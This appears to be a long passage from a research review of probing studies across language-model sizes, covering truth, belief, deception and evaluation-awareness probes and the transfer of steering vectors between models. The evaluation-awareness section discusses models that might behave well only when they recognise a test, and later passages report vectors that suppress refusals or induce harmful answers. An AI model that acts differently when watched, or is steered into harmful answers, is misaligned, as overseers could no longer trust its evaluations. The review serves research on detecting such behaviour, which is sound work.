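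Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the comparison to 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They trained logistic probes on each layer's full activation at the final token. The probe for whether the statement was true reached 95 percent accuracy even on Pythia-70M. The probe for the character's belief reached only about 60 percent on Pythia-12B and about 80 percent on Llama-2-13B. Within each family of base models, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of parameter count.

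Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the gap between Pythia-12B and Llama-2-13B to Llama-2's larger training data. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests, raised accuracy by up to 29 points on Llama-2-7B, and the tuned 7B model did better than the untuned 13B model. Tuning made little difference on the 70B model. For Pythia-6.9B they report a gain of up to 26 points, but they also report that the tuned model only matches Pythia-12B, at about 60 percent. Both can be true only if the 26-point gain was measured at a single layer rather than between each model's best scores, because otherwise the untuned model would be far below chance.

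Belief probes were also sensitive to the prompt. Accuracy usually fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement, added a statement from another story, or specified that the statement referred to the end of the story. Accuracy rose when they told the model what the character believed at the start. The same changes hardly affected the accuracy of probes for whether the statement was true, which stayed at about 95 percent or above.

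The controls in this study guard against overfitting. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, and probes restricted to the main directions of variation kept most of their accuracy. But shuffling the labels removes any surface cue along with the real signal, so it cannot establish Bortoletto and colleagues' conclusion that the probes do not rely on spurious correlations. Such a cue seems likely for the truth labels. In the example story, the true statement always names the kind of milk that appears last, and a 70-million-parameter model could detect that without tracking what is in the pitcher. A baseline using only word order and word counts would show how much of the 95 percent this cue explains. The belief labels are harder to guess this way because the label for the same statement depends on whether Noor saw the swap.

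Other evidence suggests that reasoning about beliefs builds on simpler abilities. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested the answers, rather than the activations, of Pythia and OLMo-2 models at different points in training. Models needed both sufficient size and enough training to do better than chance on false-belief stories. They generally learned to track the situation before they could track beliefs, and remained better at it. However, they still tracked the situation imperfectly. When the 13B OLMo-2 model was asked about a character who always knows where an object is, its answers varied with what a different character knew, and with verbs such as "thinks" that do not imply knowledge.

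A model might also distinguish belief from reality in a way that these probes would miss. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". They report that the activations for the colours do not mark which one Anna believes and which one is real, and that the model separates the two when it processes the question and selects a colour. BigToM probes use the activation after a statement, with no question about the character. If small models determine whose belief is relevant only when given a question, probing after the question would give higher scores.

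### Deceptive arguments

The clearest apparent size threshold for any of these properties comes from *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025). The study tested four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two DeepSeek models, with 1.5 and 7 billion, that were also trained to reason at length. The researchers gave each model exam questions with two possible answers and told it to argue for one of them. The prompt allowed it to put persuasiveness before accuracy. They counted an argument for the wrong answer as deceptive, then trained logistic probes on the activation at the end of each argument.

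Probe accuracy was near chance for the 1.5B models, 70 to 80 percent for Qwen models of 7B and above, and over 90 percent for reasoning models. The exact size at which accuracy rises above chance is uncertain, since the paper elsewhere reports accuracy "under 0.7" for models below 3B, which could be well above chance. The figure for reasoning models comes from only one model, the 7B DeepSeek. Its reasoning might include the right answer before the argument for the wrong one, which would make the probe's task easier.

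Each model wrote the arguments on which the researchers probed it, so the small models differed from the large ones in what they wrote as well as in how they encoded it. An evaluation of the arguments classed 66.5 percent of the responses from the 1.5B Qwen model as deceptive, compared with 79.2 percent for the 14B model. If these percentages refer to arguments that were meant to be deceptive, and those make up half the data, a probe that perfectly detected real deception would agree with the labels

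1.5B: 1 − 0.335/2 = 83% of the time

14B: 1 − 0.208/2 = 90% of the time

The researchers also filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions, which should raise both limits. The small model's failure to write deceptive arguments can therefore explain only a small part of the difference.

Missing knowledge could explain more. A model that does not know the right answer is not deceiving anyone when it argues for the wrong one, and its activations need not differ between arguing for the wrong answer and arguing for the right one. If a probe detects deception perfectly when the model knows the answer and guesses at random otherwise, its accuracy is 50 percent plus half the percentage of answers the model knows. Scores of 70 to 80 percent would then mean the model knows 40 to 60 percent of the answers. Boxo and colleagues selected questions partly for how much they depend on factual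 recall, but they do not report whether each model could answer them. A 1.5B model surely knows some of the answers, so a score at chance would need a further explanation, such as a weak signal or too little training data for the probe.

The probes also may not detect deception. The labels depend only on whether the argument supports the right answer, so a probe for truth would perform just as well. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture real deception, because the prompt largely determines what the model does. Their probes detect some difference between right and wrong arguments in larger models, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model of any size encodes an intention to deceive.

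Boxo and colleagues also counted deception-related directions by training a probe, removing its direction from the activations, and repeating the process on what remained until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in the 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 14B Qwen and 7B DeepSeek models, which may mean that larger models represent deception in many more ways.

But this method can find several directions even if a model encodes the property along only one. In the earlier example with the strong length signal, truth shifted only the first entry of the activation, and the logistic probe used the direction (1, −1). After the removal of that direction, the only information left is the sum of the two entries:

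| Statement | Activation | Sum of entries | Second entry alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (5, 3) | 8 | 3 |
| True, short | (−1, −3) | −4 | −3 |
| False, long | (1, 3) | 4 | 3 |
| False, short | (−5, −3) | −8 | −3 |

The sum still ranks three of the four true–false pairs correctly, so a second probe would find a second "truth direction". Removing the difference between the class averages instead leaves only the second entry, which carries no information about truth. Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that no linear probe can do better than a constant answer whenever two classes have the same average activation. Removing one direction is therefore always enough for a property with two values, as Marks and Tegmark explain. The counts probably reflect how many other features overlap with the signal and how strong the signal is, both of which could grow with model size. They do not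 show that larger models have a hundred separate representations of deception.

### Separating missing knowledge from missing abstraction

A model must compare a text with other information to recognize truth, belief or deception. Raw accuracy across model sizes does not show whether a small model lacks that information or fails to make the comparison.

For all three properties, further training can raise a probe's score without making the model larger. On Gemma-2-2B, instruction tuning raised the AUROC of Vicidomini's single truth direction from 0.777 to 0.876. The model did not recall a larger share of facts, and the logistic probe improved only from 0.875 to 0.883, so the tuning seems to have concentrated existing information along one direction. Tuning also improved the belief probes on Llama-2-7B, and deception probes scored higher on the 7B DeepSeek model than on the Qwen model of the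 same size. Capacity evidently did not limit the probe scores on these base models, but there is no comparable evidence for models below 1 billion parameters.

A different test suits each property:

| Property | What a small model may lack | Test | Result if only this is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The facts | Score the probe only on facts that models of every size know | Small and large models score alike |
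| Belief | A record of what happened and what the character saw | Train separate probes for reality, for what the character saw and for belief | The small model also fails on reality or on what the character saw |
| Deception | The right answers, or the skill to argue against them | Have every model read the same arguments, on questions it can answer | The small model's score rises to the large model's |

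A test of whether a model encodes truth needs a measure of the model's factual knowledge that does not depend on the probe. Vicidomini used a "knowledge gate" that kept only the kinds of fact on which a model's truth direction had an AUROC above 0.6. For OLMo-2-1B, 13 of 33 kinds passed. The gate makes the remaining directions more reliable, but it cannot show whether a kind of fact failed because the model lacks the facts or because it does not encode their truth. Testing the model with questions in several formats would be a better filter. If about a third of the facts pass this filter for a small model, a study needs roughly 2,400 facts to get the 780 test items that can reliably detect an accuracy of 55 percent.

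The facts a small model can recall also tend to be common, and common facts may be easier to encode. A researcher could avoid this confound by training models of every size on the same invented facts and checking that each model can recall them. If a truth probe trained on other facts immediately worked on the new ones in a small model, the model had been missing only the facts. If the model could recall the new facts but no linear probe separated true statements about them from false ones, it would be more likely that the model encodes their truth non-linearly or not at all.

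Vicidomini recommends checking that a model can perform a task before probing for it. In an informal trial, Qwen2.5-1.5B did not complete simple deductions about invented objects, such as which of three was heaviest, so Vicidomini ruled out probing it for logical truth. This check is sensible for facts but too strict as a general rule, because small models often encode distinctions they cannot make in their output.

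The belief studies come closest to showing a missing abstraction. The stories supply all the facts, and on Pythia-70M a probe can tell whether a statement is true. The text also states directly whether the character saw the change, so a probe could probably read that too. The smaller Pythia models seem to lack a linear encoding of the two combined. A probe that multiplies two weighted sums would show whether both parts are available, but the probe itself would be combining them. The truth labels also need a word-based baseline, because a model that only tracks which kind of milk is mentioned last has no representation of what is true to combine with what the character saw.

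Giving every model the same arguments to read removes differences in writing skill, but it changes the task from deceiving someone to assessing whether another writer's argument is true. To study deception itself, researchers would need to compare honest mistakes with cases in which a model misleads someone without being told to, even though it can demonstrably answer correctly. Small models may produce too few such cases to train a probe, and that lack of data would not be evidence about how they encode deception.

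## Two conflicting studies of evaluation awareness

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass its safety evaluations and still misbehave in ordinary use. Researchers therefore probe for evaluation awareness, which in these studies means only that a probe can distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts (deployment prompts) using the model's activations. A probe can do this by detecting the lettered answer options that often come with test questions, so its success doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested.

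Two studies used nearly the same method but reached conflicting conclusions about whether evaluation awareness grows with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report that it grows according to a power law. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no consistent growth. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) appeared four months after Manek's paper and still cites the power-law result without qualification.

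### The shared method

Both studies took their probes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which examined only the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The training data are 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation? (A) Yes (B) No". The researcher appends each answer in turn and records the activation at the answer token. The probe, v, is a mass-mean probe scaled to length 1 that points from answers that imply deployment towards answers that imply testing.

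The test data are 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from deployment. A prompt's score is the average of v · x over the activations x of its tokens. Both studies computed the AUROC of these scores at every layer and reported the highest. Choosing the layer this way can fit noise in the test prompts, even though the probe is not trained on them.

Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They plotted the distance of each model's best AUROC from 0.5 against its parameter count N and described the trend as a power law, which has the form

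|AUROC − 0.5| = c × N^α

with α above zero. This cannot hold indefinitely, because the distance cannot exceed 0.5. The main analysis covers Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1. It leaves out Qwen 2.5, whose scores did not rise with size. The four remaining families seem to supply only ten models, so the count of 15 apparently includes the Qwen models.

Manek tested 11 models. Relative depth in the table is the best layer's number divided by the total number of layers. The last column gives each model's own accuracy when asked to classify the 400 prompts as evaluation or deployment.

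| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
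| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

With 400 prompts and an AUROC of about 0.75, the standard error is roughly 0.024. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the drop between the 3B and 7B Qwen models, but it could easily explain the difference between the 14B and 32B models.

### Different families and an exclusion

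The two studies overlap in only one model family, Qwen 2.5. Chaudhary and colleagues report in an appendix that Qwen scores did not rise with size, that several Qwen models peaked in late layers, and that the 32B model peaked at layer 2. Manek found the same. Much of the conflict therefore comes from which families each study counted.

Chaudhary and colleagues justified the exclusion partly by citing earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training, but those reports concerned mathematics benchmarks. Manek checked the Situational Awareness Dataset by giving each model the first 60 percent of 50 questions and comparing its continuation with the real one. The overlap was low for every model, and no higher for Qwen than for the others. All models also predicted these prompts less well than similar ones from another part of the dataset. Qwen's training data may still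 have discussed AI testing in general, but these checks remove the main reason for treating Qwen differently. Chaudhary and colleagues also kept Gemma 3 27B, which departed from the trend and peaked at layer 3, much like the excluded 32B Qwen model.

Manek describes the earlier study, by Chaudhary and colleagues, as having one or two sizes per family. It has two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) but five of Gemma 3. The more serious problem is that fitting a single line to several families mixes the effect of size with the effects of other differences between them. The top of the size range depends on the 70B Llama model, and Nguyen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.816 for a Llama model of that size. In Manek's study, Llama 3.2 1B scores higher with a seventieth of the parameters. If Chaudhary and colleagues had included it, it would have been a large outlier near the lower end of their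 curve.

A third paper, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), uses the same kind of probe and the same source of prompts, and reports the best layer's AUROC for 36 model variants with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 1B again has the highest score, at 0.860, and the 3B model scores 0.696, so Manek's Llama results replicate closely. Instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models rise from 0.680 at 1B to 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B, as Chaudhary and colleagues would predict. Qwen3 shows no such rise, and Gemma 2 rises between 2B and 9B, where Manek found a fall. Across all 36 variants, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of parameter count is about −0.05, so there is no general trend in this range of sizes, though an individual family may have one.

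### What distance from 0.5 hides

Chaudhary and colleagues measure how far an AUROC is from 0.5, so they score 0.2 the same as 0.8. But at 0.2, the probe ranks a deployment prompt as more test-like than a test prompt four times out of five. The two studies could therefore report different results for the same activations. If a model had an AUROC of 0.70 at one layer and 0.20 at another, Chaudhary and colleagues would choose the second layer and record a distance of 0.30, while Manek would choose the first and record an AUROC of 0.70.

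Such reversals are evidently common. For Gemma 3 12B, Nayan and colleagues report a best AUROC of 0.810 but an average of only 0.506 over all layers, so many layers must score below 0.5. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes from 16 carefully matched pairs of prompts and still found scores below chance at several layers, especially in Olmo models.

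Manek's scores have a related problem. A higher probe score is meant to indicate testing, but Manek counts deployment as the positive class, so a high AUROC literally means that deployment prompts look more test-like. Manek argues that the sign has no fixed meaning, because the probe comes from answer tokens while the scores average over whole prompts. This is reasonable, but it weakens the case that the direction represents being tested, because a direction that reflected prompt length would also separate the two classes, with either sign.

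### The best of many layers

Choosing the best layer on the test prompts inflates AUROC just as it inflates accuracy. With n₁ and n₂ prompts in the two classes, the standard error of AUROC under chance is

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂)) = √(401 / 480,000) = 0.029

If the errors at different layers were independent and roughly normal, the best layer would stray this far by luck:

| Layers searched | Average best AUROC | Average largest distance from 0.5 | Distance exceeded 5% of the time |
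|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| 24 | 0.556 | 0.065 | 0.089 |
| 80 | 0.570 | 0.077 | 0.099 |

Ignoring the sign makes the inflation worse, because the search can then pick the score that is most extreme by chance in either direction. Larger models usually have more layers to search, so chance also produces a slight upward trend with size.

Choosing the best of a real model's layers inflates the AUROC less than choosing among independent layers, because neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors. If the errors at every pair of layers had a correlation r, the average inflation would be multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.75 it would halve, giving an average best AUROC of 0.528 for 24 layers and 0.535 for 80. If all layers ranked the prompts identically, choosing the best one would not inflate the AUROC at all.

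Sampling noise can explain a score like Gemma 2 27B's 0.586, because the best of 46 independent layers would exceed 0.588 from noise alone about 5 percent of the time. It cannot explain scores of 0.7 and above, or the Llama results that appear in two studies.

A larger danger is that the prompts in the two classes differ in ways unrelated to awareness. On the same dataset, Nguyen and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.584 from prompt length and 0.598 from the number of special characters. A probe direction with no connection to testing can pick up such differences at some layer, and a search over layers will find that layer. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a random direction, which scored 0.517, but they tried it at only one layer. A fair comparison would use many random directions and search over all layers for each, as for the probe.

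### Does the best layer move earlier in larger models?

Manek's main positive finding is that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. In Qwen, it is near the end of the network for the 1.5B and 3B models and at the very beginning for the 14B and 32B models. In Gemma 2, it moves from about 0.9 of the way through the network to 0.3, while in Llama 3.2 it is in the middle at both sizes. Manek cautiously suggests that small models need many layers to derive the distinction from local cues, whereas larger ones encode it more abstractly and in early layers.

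The result for Qwen 14B fits that explanation poorly. Its relative depth of 0.021 is layer 1 of 48, and Manek reads each layer before its attention step. At that point the activation is only the token's starting vector, and the model has not yet combined any words. The answer token is "A" or "B", so if a share a of the test answers are "A", the difference between the class averages is

μ_test − μ_deploy = (2a − 1)(e_A − e_B)

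where e_A and e_B are the starting vectors of the two letters. After scaling, the probe is simply the direction between the letters A and B. It cannot have learned anything about testing, yet it reaches an AUROC of 0.754, presumably because the two kinds of prompt use different words. If Manek's numbering were off by one, the activations would have passed through a single layer, which leaves little more room for an abstract concept.

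The best layer is also unstable. Nayan and colleagues ran each Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on and off, which changes the prompt but not the weights. The best layer of the 8B model moved from 4 to 20, and that of the 14B model from 6 to 33. They also found the best layer of Gemma 2 9B at layer 4, whereas Manek found it near the end. When several layers have similar scores, small changes determine which one scores highest. The depth shift may be real in Qwen 2.5, where Chaudhary and colleagues saw a similar pattern, but we can infer little from it about how size changes the encoding until a study compares scores across all layers.

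Prompt wording is another source of disagreement. According to the blog post *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, Chaudhary and colleagues kept an instruction to guess between testing and deployment in front of the test prompts, while Nguyen and colleagues used it only when building the probe. The post tested Gemma 3 with and without the instruction at each stage, for four combinations in all. Adding the instruction when building the probe lowered the 1B model's AUROC but raised the 4B model's substantially and moved its best layer from the first to a late one. The choice of prompt can therefore change which of two model sizes appears more aware. Chaudhary and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B's score varied substantially with the template used to format its conversations.

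### Probe scores and the models' answers

As with number comparison and judgments of solution quality, the probes often find a distinction that the models' answers miss. AUROC and accuracy are different scales, however. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold gives an accuracy of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

Qwen 3B's probe score of 0.792 then corresponds to about 72 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for its answers. Llama 3.2 1B's probe scores 79 percent and its answers 51 percent, though only 60 percent of its answers were in a usable format. Gemma 2 9B's probe and answers both score about 61 percent, while Gemma 2 2B's answers score higher than its probe, at 77 percent compared with 69 percent.

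Manek used one question format, and another format might change these gaps. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models whether conversation transcripts came from evaluations. The AUROC of the answers rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, and instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Across models, these scores did not correlate with the probe scores. Larger models may therefore be somewhat better at recognising tests when asked, even though this kind of probe shows no trend with size.

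Spontaneous remarks, a third measure, match the probes no better. Heidari and colleagues had another model judge whether six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters mentioned being tested. At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses contained no sign of it, and the correlation between probe scores and these judgments did not exceed 0.19 at any layer.

### What would settle the question

A decisive study first has to separate whether a prompt is a test from whether it is formatted like one. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a logistic probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as tests and casual user requests as deployment. When Devbunova rewrote the user requests as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5 percent of them as tests. It classified none of the conversational test prompts as tests. Training on all four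 combinations of purpose and format reduced the share of rewritten requests misclassified as tests to 7.2 percent, and the probe then recognized 100 percent of the conversational tests.

This design is the right starting point, but the conversational tests all came from one collection of dialogues, which the new probe could have learned to recognise. A larger version would use several sources for each combination and hold out whole sources for testing. It would also train logistic probes alongside mass-mean probes. On Gemma 2 9B, Nayan and colleagues' logistic probe, trained on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, reached 0.996 on held-out prompts, while a mass-mean probe stayed near chance. Scores that close to 1 leave larger models almost no room to improve, so the new prompts have to be harder as well as better balanced.

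The models should come from several families with at least five or six sizes each, and before seeing results, the researchers should commit to reporting every family. The Pythia suite would hold the training text constant, but instruction-tuned families are needed too, because Heidari and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened the separation in Olmo 3. All models should receive the same instructions, formatted with each developer's template.

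For each model, the researchers would choose the layer and the sign on one set of prompts and report the AUROC on another. They would need roughly 740 new prompts per class to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two models that score about 0.75. To test a single model against chance, they could shuffle the prompts' labels a thousand times and repeat the search over layers and signs each time, which accounts for correlations between layers. The baselines would be word counts, starting vectors, random directions and untrained copies of the models.

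If larger models in most families then scored higher on unfamiliar sources, and beat those baselines by a wider margin, Chaudhary and colleagues would be right that evaluation awareness increases with model size, though perhaps not that it follows a power law. If scores rose only on tests that looked like benchmarks, larger models would just be encoding the format more clearly.

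## Whether findings in small models carry over to large ones

In research on evaluation awareness, results at some model sizes predicted results at others poorly. Interpretability research relies on small models to predict results in larger ones because detailed experiments cost far less on small models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) asks which parts of a claim about one model's internals should hold in other models. For example, two models might follow the same steps but in different layers.

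### Features that appear, split or stay the same

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for over 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, parts of speech and facts about people. Each probe used only a fixed number, k, of neurons, the individual units inside each MLP. When k is 1, the probe succeeds only if a single neuron tracks the feature.

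On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons, but this varied by feature. Parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" looked much the same at every size. Programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, and some of these features had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. A few very simple features, such as capitalisation, seemed more concentrated in the smallest models.

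Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models split such features. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and shouting. Suppose there are four equally common reasons for capitals, and the larger model has a perfect neuron for each. Its best single neuron then catches a quarter of the cases with no false alarms, which gives an F1 score of

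2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

A single-neuron probe would score 1 on the small model and lower on the larger one, even though the larger model represents more about capitals. A probe with four neurons would remove the difference. Gurnee and colleagues warn that datasets may transfer poorly between model sizes for this reason.

Both the 70M model and the 6.9B model have neurons that respond almost only to French text. Setting one of these neurons to zero raised the loss on French by 8 percent in the 70M model but by only 0.2 percent in the 6.9B model. The larger model has 43 times as many neurons, and the effect is 40 times smaller. The effect measured in the small model would therefore be a large overestimate of how much a single neuron matters in the large one.

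In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report a much sharper change across ten Pythia sizes. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the 12B model's activations for exam questions and kept the features that a language model could label reliably, such as "Newton's Laws Applications". They then fed the autoencoder activations from the smaller models and counted how many of these features became active. Models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated under 5 percent of them, while the 410M model activated about 95 percent. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity to store these concepts.

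But the threshold may come from the method. The autoencoder was built for the 12B model, so Sawmya and colleagues had to rotate the smaller models' activations to match that model's as closely as possible. The angles between activations in the 14M model had a correlation of only 0.34 with those in the 12B model. This correlation rose sharply from 410M upwards, the same size at which the features appeared. The autoencoder also allows only one active feature per question, so a low feature count may mean that badly aligned activations were all assigned to the same few features.

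The 12B model's training history adds to this doubt. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the share of active features fell by 31.8 percentage points, and over the next 10,000 steps it rose by 55.9 points. The count probably reflects how closely activations match those of the finished 12B model, since the model surely did not forget nearly a third of the concepts and then relearn them. A probe trained directly on Pythia-160M would be a better test, and it could almost certainly distinguish physics questions from history questions, because the words alone indicate the subject.

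### Circuits across training and size

A circuit is the set of attention heads and MLPs that a model uses for a task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits through training in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and tested behaviour up to 12 billion. They used four simple tasks:

- completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"
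- choosing a pronoun that matches the gender usually associated with a name
- giving a war an end year later than its start year
- making a verb agree with its subject

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance when they replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from a misleading prompt. Unlike a probe, this method tests what the model uses.

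The John and Mary task was studied most closely. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to direct attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name. Every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used the same overall procedure, although the 160M model lacked one type of head that the larger ones used to detect repetition. The 70M model never learned the task. The heads that copy the name emerged after 2 to 8 billion training tokens at every size, and the 6.9B and 12B models learned the task no faster than mid-sized ones.

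Individual attention heads can change roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, yet the model continued to perform the task. A claim about what a particular head does may therefore not hold even for a later snapshot of the same model.

Larger models also had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. With only six models, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the year task's does. Attention design may matter more than size. Pythia uses multi-head attention, in which every head computes its own keys and values (the vectors that determine what it attends to and what it copies). In grouped-query attention, which many newer models use, several heads share them. According to *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), circuits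 in grouped-query models concentrate in one or two heads, while those in multi-head models spread over tens to hundreds. The trend in Pythia may therefore not hold in newer models.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn, and they caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Their results support inferring that a larger model uses the same algorithm as a small one when both can do the task, but they do not show how a large model does something that small models cannot.

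### Fitting a map between two models

Researchers can also test directly whether two models represent a concept in related ways, by taking a direction from one and using it in the other. The models usually have different widths, so this requires a map. The researcher runs the same text through both models, records the activations h_S in the small one and h_L in the large one, and finds the matrix A and offset b that minimise the average squared error of

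h_L ≈ A h_S + b

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between the hidden states of different-sized models, using ten million tokens of general text. For Gemma-2 2B and 9B, whose hidden states have widths of 2,304 and 3,584, the map's matrix has about 8.3 million entries.

A steering vector v is usually the difference between two average activations, for instance for refusals and compliant answers. The offset then cancels:

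(A μ₁ + b) − (A μ₀ + b) = A(μ₁ − μ₀) = A v

The researcher adds A v to the large model's activations and checks whether its behaviour changes as intended. Bello and colleagues' formula also adds b to the mapped vector, which would push the model in the same direction whatever the concept.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested their maps by running text through the early layers of a small model, mapping the activations across and finishing in the later layers of a larger one. The losses in predicting the next token were:

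| Models | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small model's early layers, large model's later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

The larger model's later layers can evidently use the mapped activations, but no combination predicts text better than the small model alone. One limit is that an affine map from 2,304 dimensions can reach only a 2,304-dimensional subspace of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions, so it cannot produce features outside that subspace.

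### Which directions transfer

Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight classification tasks, then mapped Pythia-160M's activations into the smaller model's activation space. The original probes did about as well on the mapped activations as new probes trained on Pythia-160M. The researchers also transferred a sparse autoencoder between the two models. The transferred autoencoder needed further training, but reached high quality with 30 to 50 percent less computation than one trained from scratch.

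Transferring steering vectors from a small model to a larger one gave mixed results. Bello and colleagues took a vector that controls refusals in Gemma-2 2B and applied it to Gemma-2 9B. It worked about as well as the larger model's own (native) vector, though they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength. On most of a set of multiple-choice tasks, the effects of transferred and native vectors were highly correlated. Chen and colleagues used the same two models to test vectors that make a model answer in another language. The transferred vectors worked nearly as well as native ones for some languages and hardly at all for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for formatting instructions transferred less well.

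Chen and colleagues also rewrote sentences to keep the structure but change the content. They classed a GPT-2 feature as structural if it was active in every version, and as semantic otherwise. Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. If one semantic feature transfers well, that is therefore only weak evidence that another will.

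*VERS* (2026) covers the widest range of model sizes. It used a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to make models reason more briefly and express less doubt. Once mapped to the other models, the direction worked at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, although its strength needed tuning for each model. Describing the larger models' activations in words was less successful. *VERS* trained one network to describe the 1.7B model's activations and another to rebuild them from the description. This recovered 63 percent of the variance on the 1.7B model, but only 33 to 39 percent on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters.

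### What a successful transfer says about the small model

If a small model did not distinguish refusals from compliant answers, its average activations for the two would differ only because of chance and wording, and the mapped vector would be unlikely to control refusals in a larger model. A successful transfer is therefore evidence that the small model encodes the concept or something closely related to it. Transfer could also reveal a concept that a probe misses, because averaging over many texts can recover a direction that is too weak to classify single texts reliably.

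This reasoning fails if the map itself supplies the concept. The risk is greatest when researchers fit the map on the same texts that define the steering vector, as Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, did in their main experiments. Suppose there are no more texts than the small model has dimensions. The map can then normally reproduce the large model's activation for every text exactly, which gives

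A v_S = (average h_L for positive texts) − (average h_L for negative texts) = v_L

The "transferred" vector is just the large model's own steering vector, and would be even if the small model's activations were random numbers. With more texts, the fit is no longer exact, but the transferred vector is still biased toward the large model's own vector.

Huang and colleagues tested 11 concepts on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They report that steering failed in 4 of 216 cases when they fitted the map on texts about the same concept, and in 17 of 216 when the texts were about a different one. However, their two results tables contain only 108 transfers each, and by a direct count, 10 and 22 of these, respectively, did worse than no steering. On either count, most transfers succeeded even when the map was fitted on another concept, so the map cannot account for the whole effect.

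Their test of transfer from a small model to a large one lacks this safeguard. They moved a vector for harmful answers from Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-7B using a map fitted on texts about harmfulness. The vector produced harmful answers up to 54 percent of the time in the small model and at least 86 percent in the larger one. Much of that effect may have come from the larger model's own activations.

A map fitted on general text can still turn a surface cue into a concept. Suppose a small model encodes only how probable a text is, and a large model encodes truth. If the two signals have equal variance and a correlation of 0.3, the best linear prediction is

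truth signal ≈ 0.3 × probability signal

The mapped probability direction therefore points partly towards truth. Researchers usually tune the strength of a steering vector, so they could compensate for the weak match by making the vector about three times as long. The small model would then seem to have a truth direction even though it encodes only probability. The longer vector would also push the large model along everything else that correlates with probability, so unwanted side effects would be a warning sign of this mistake.

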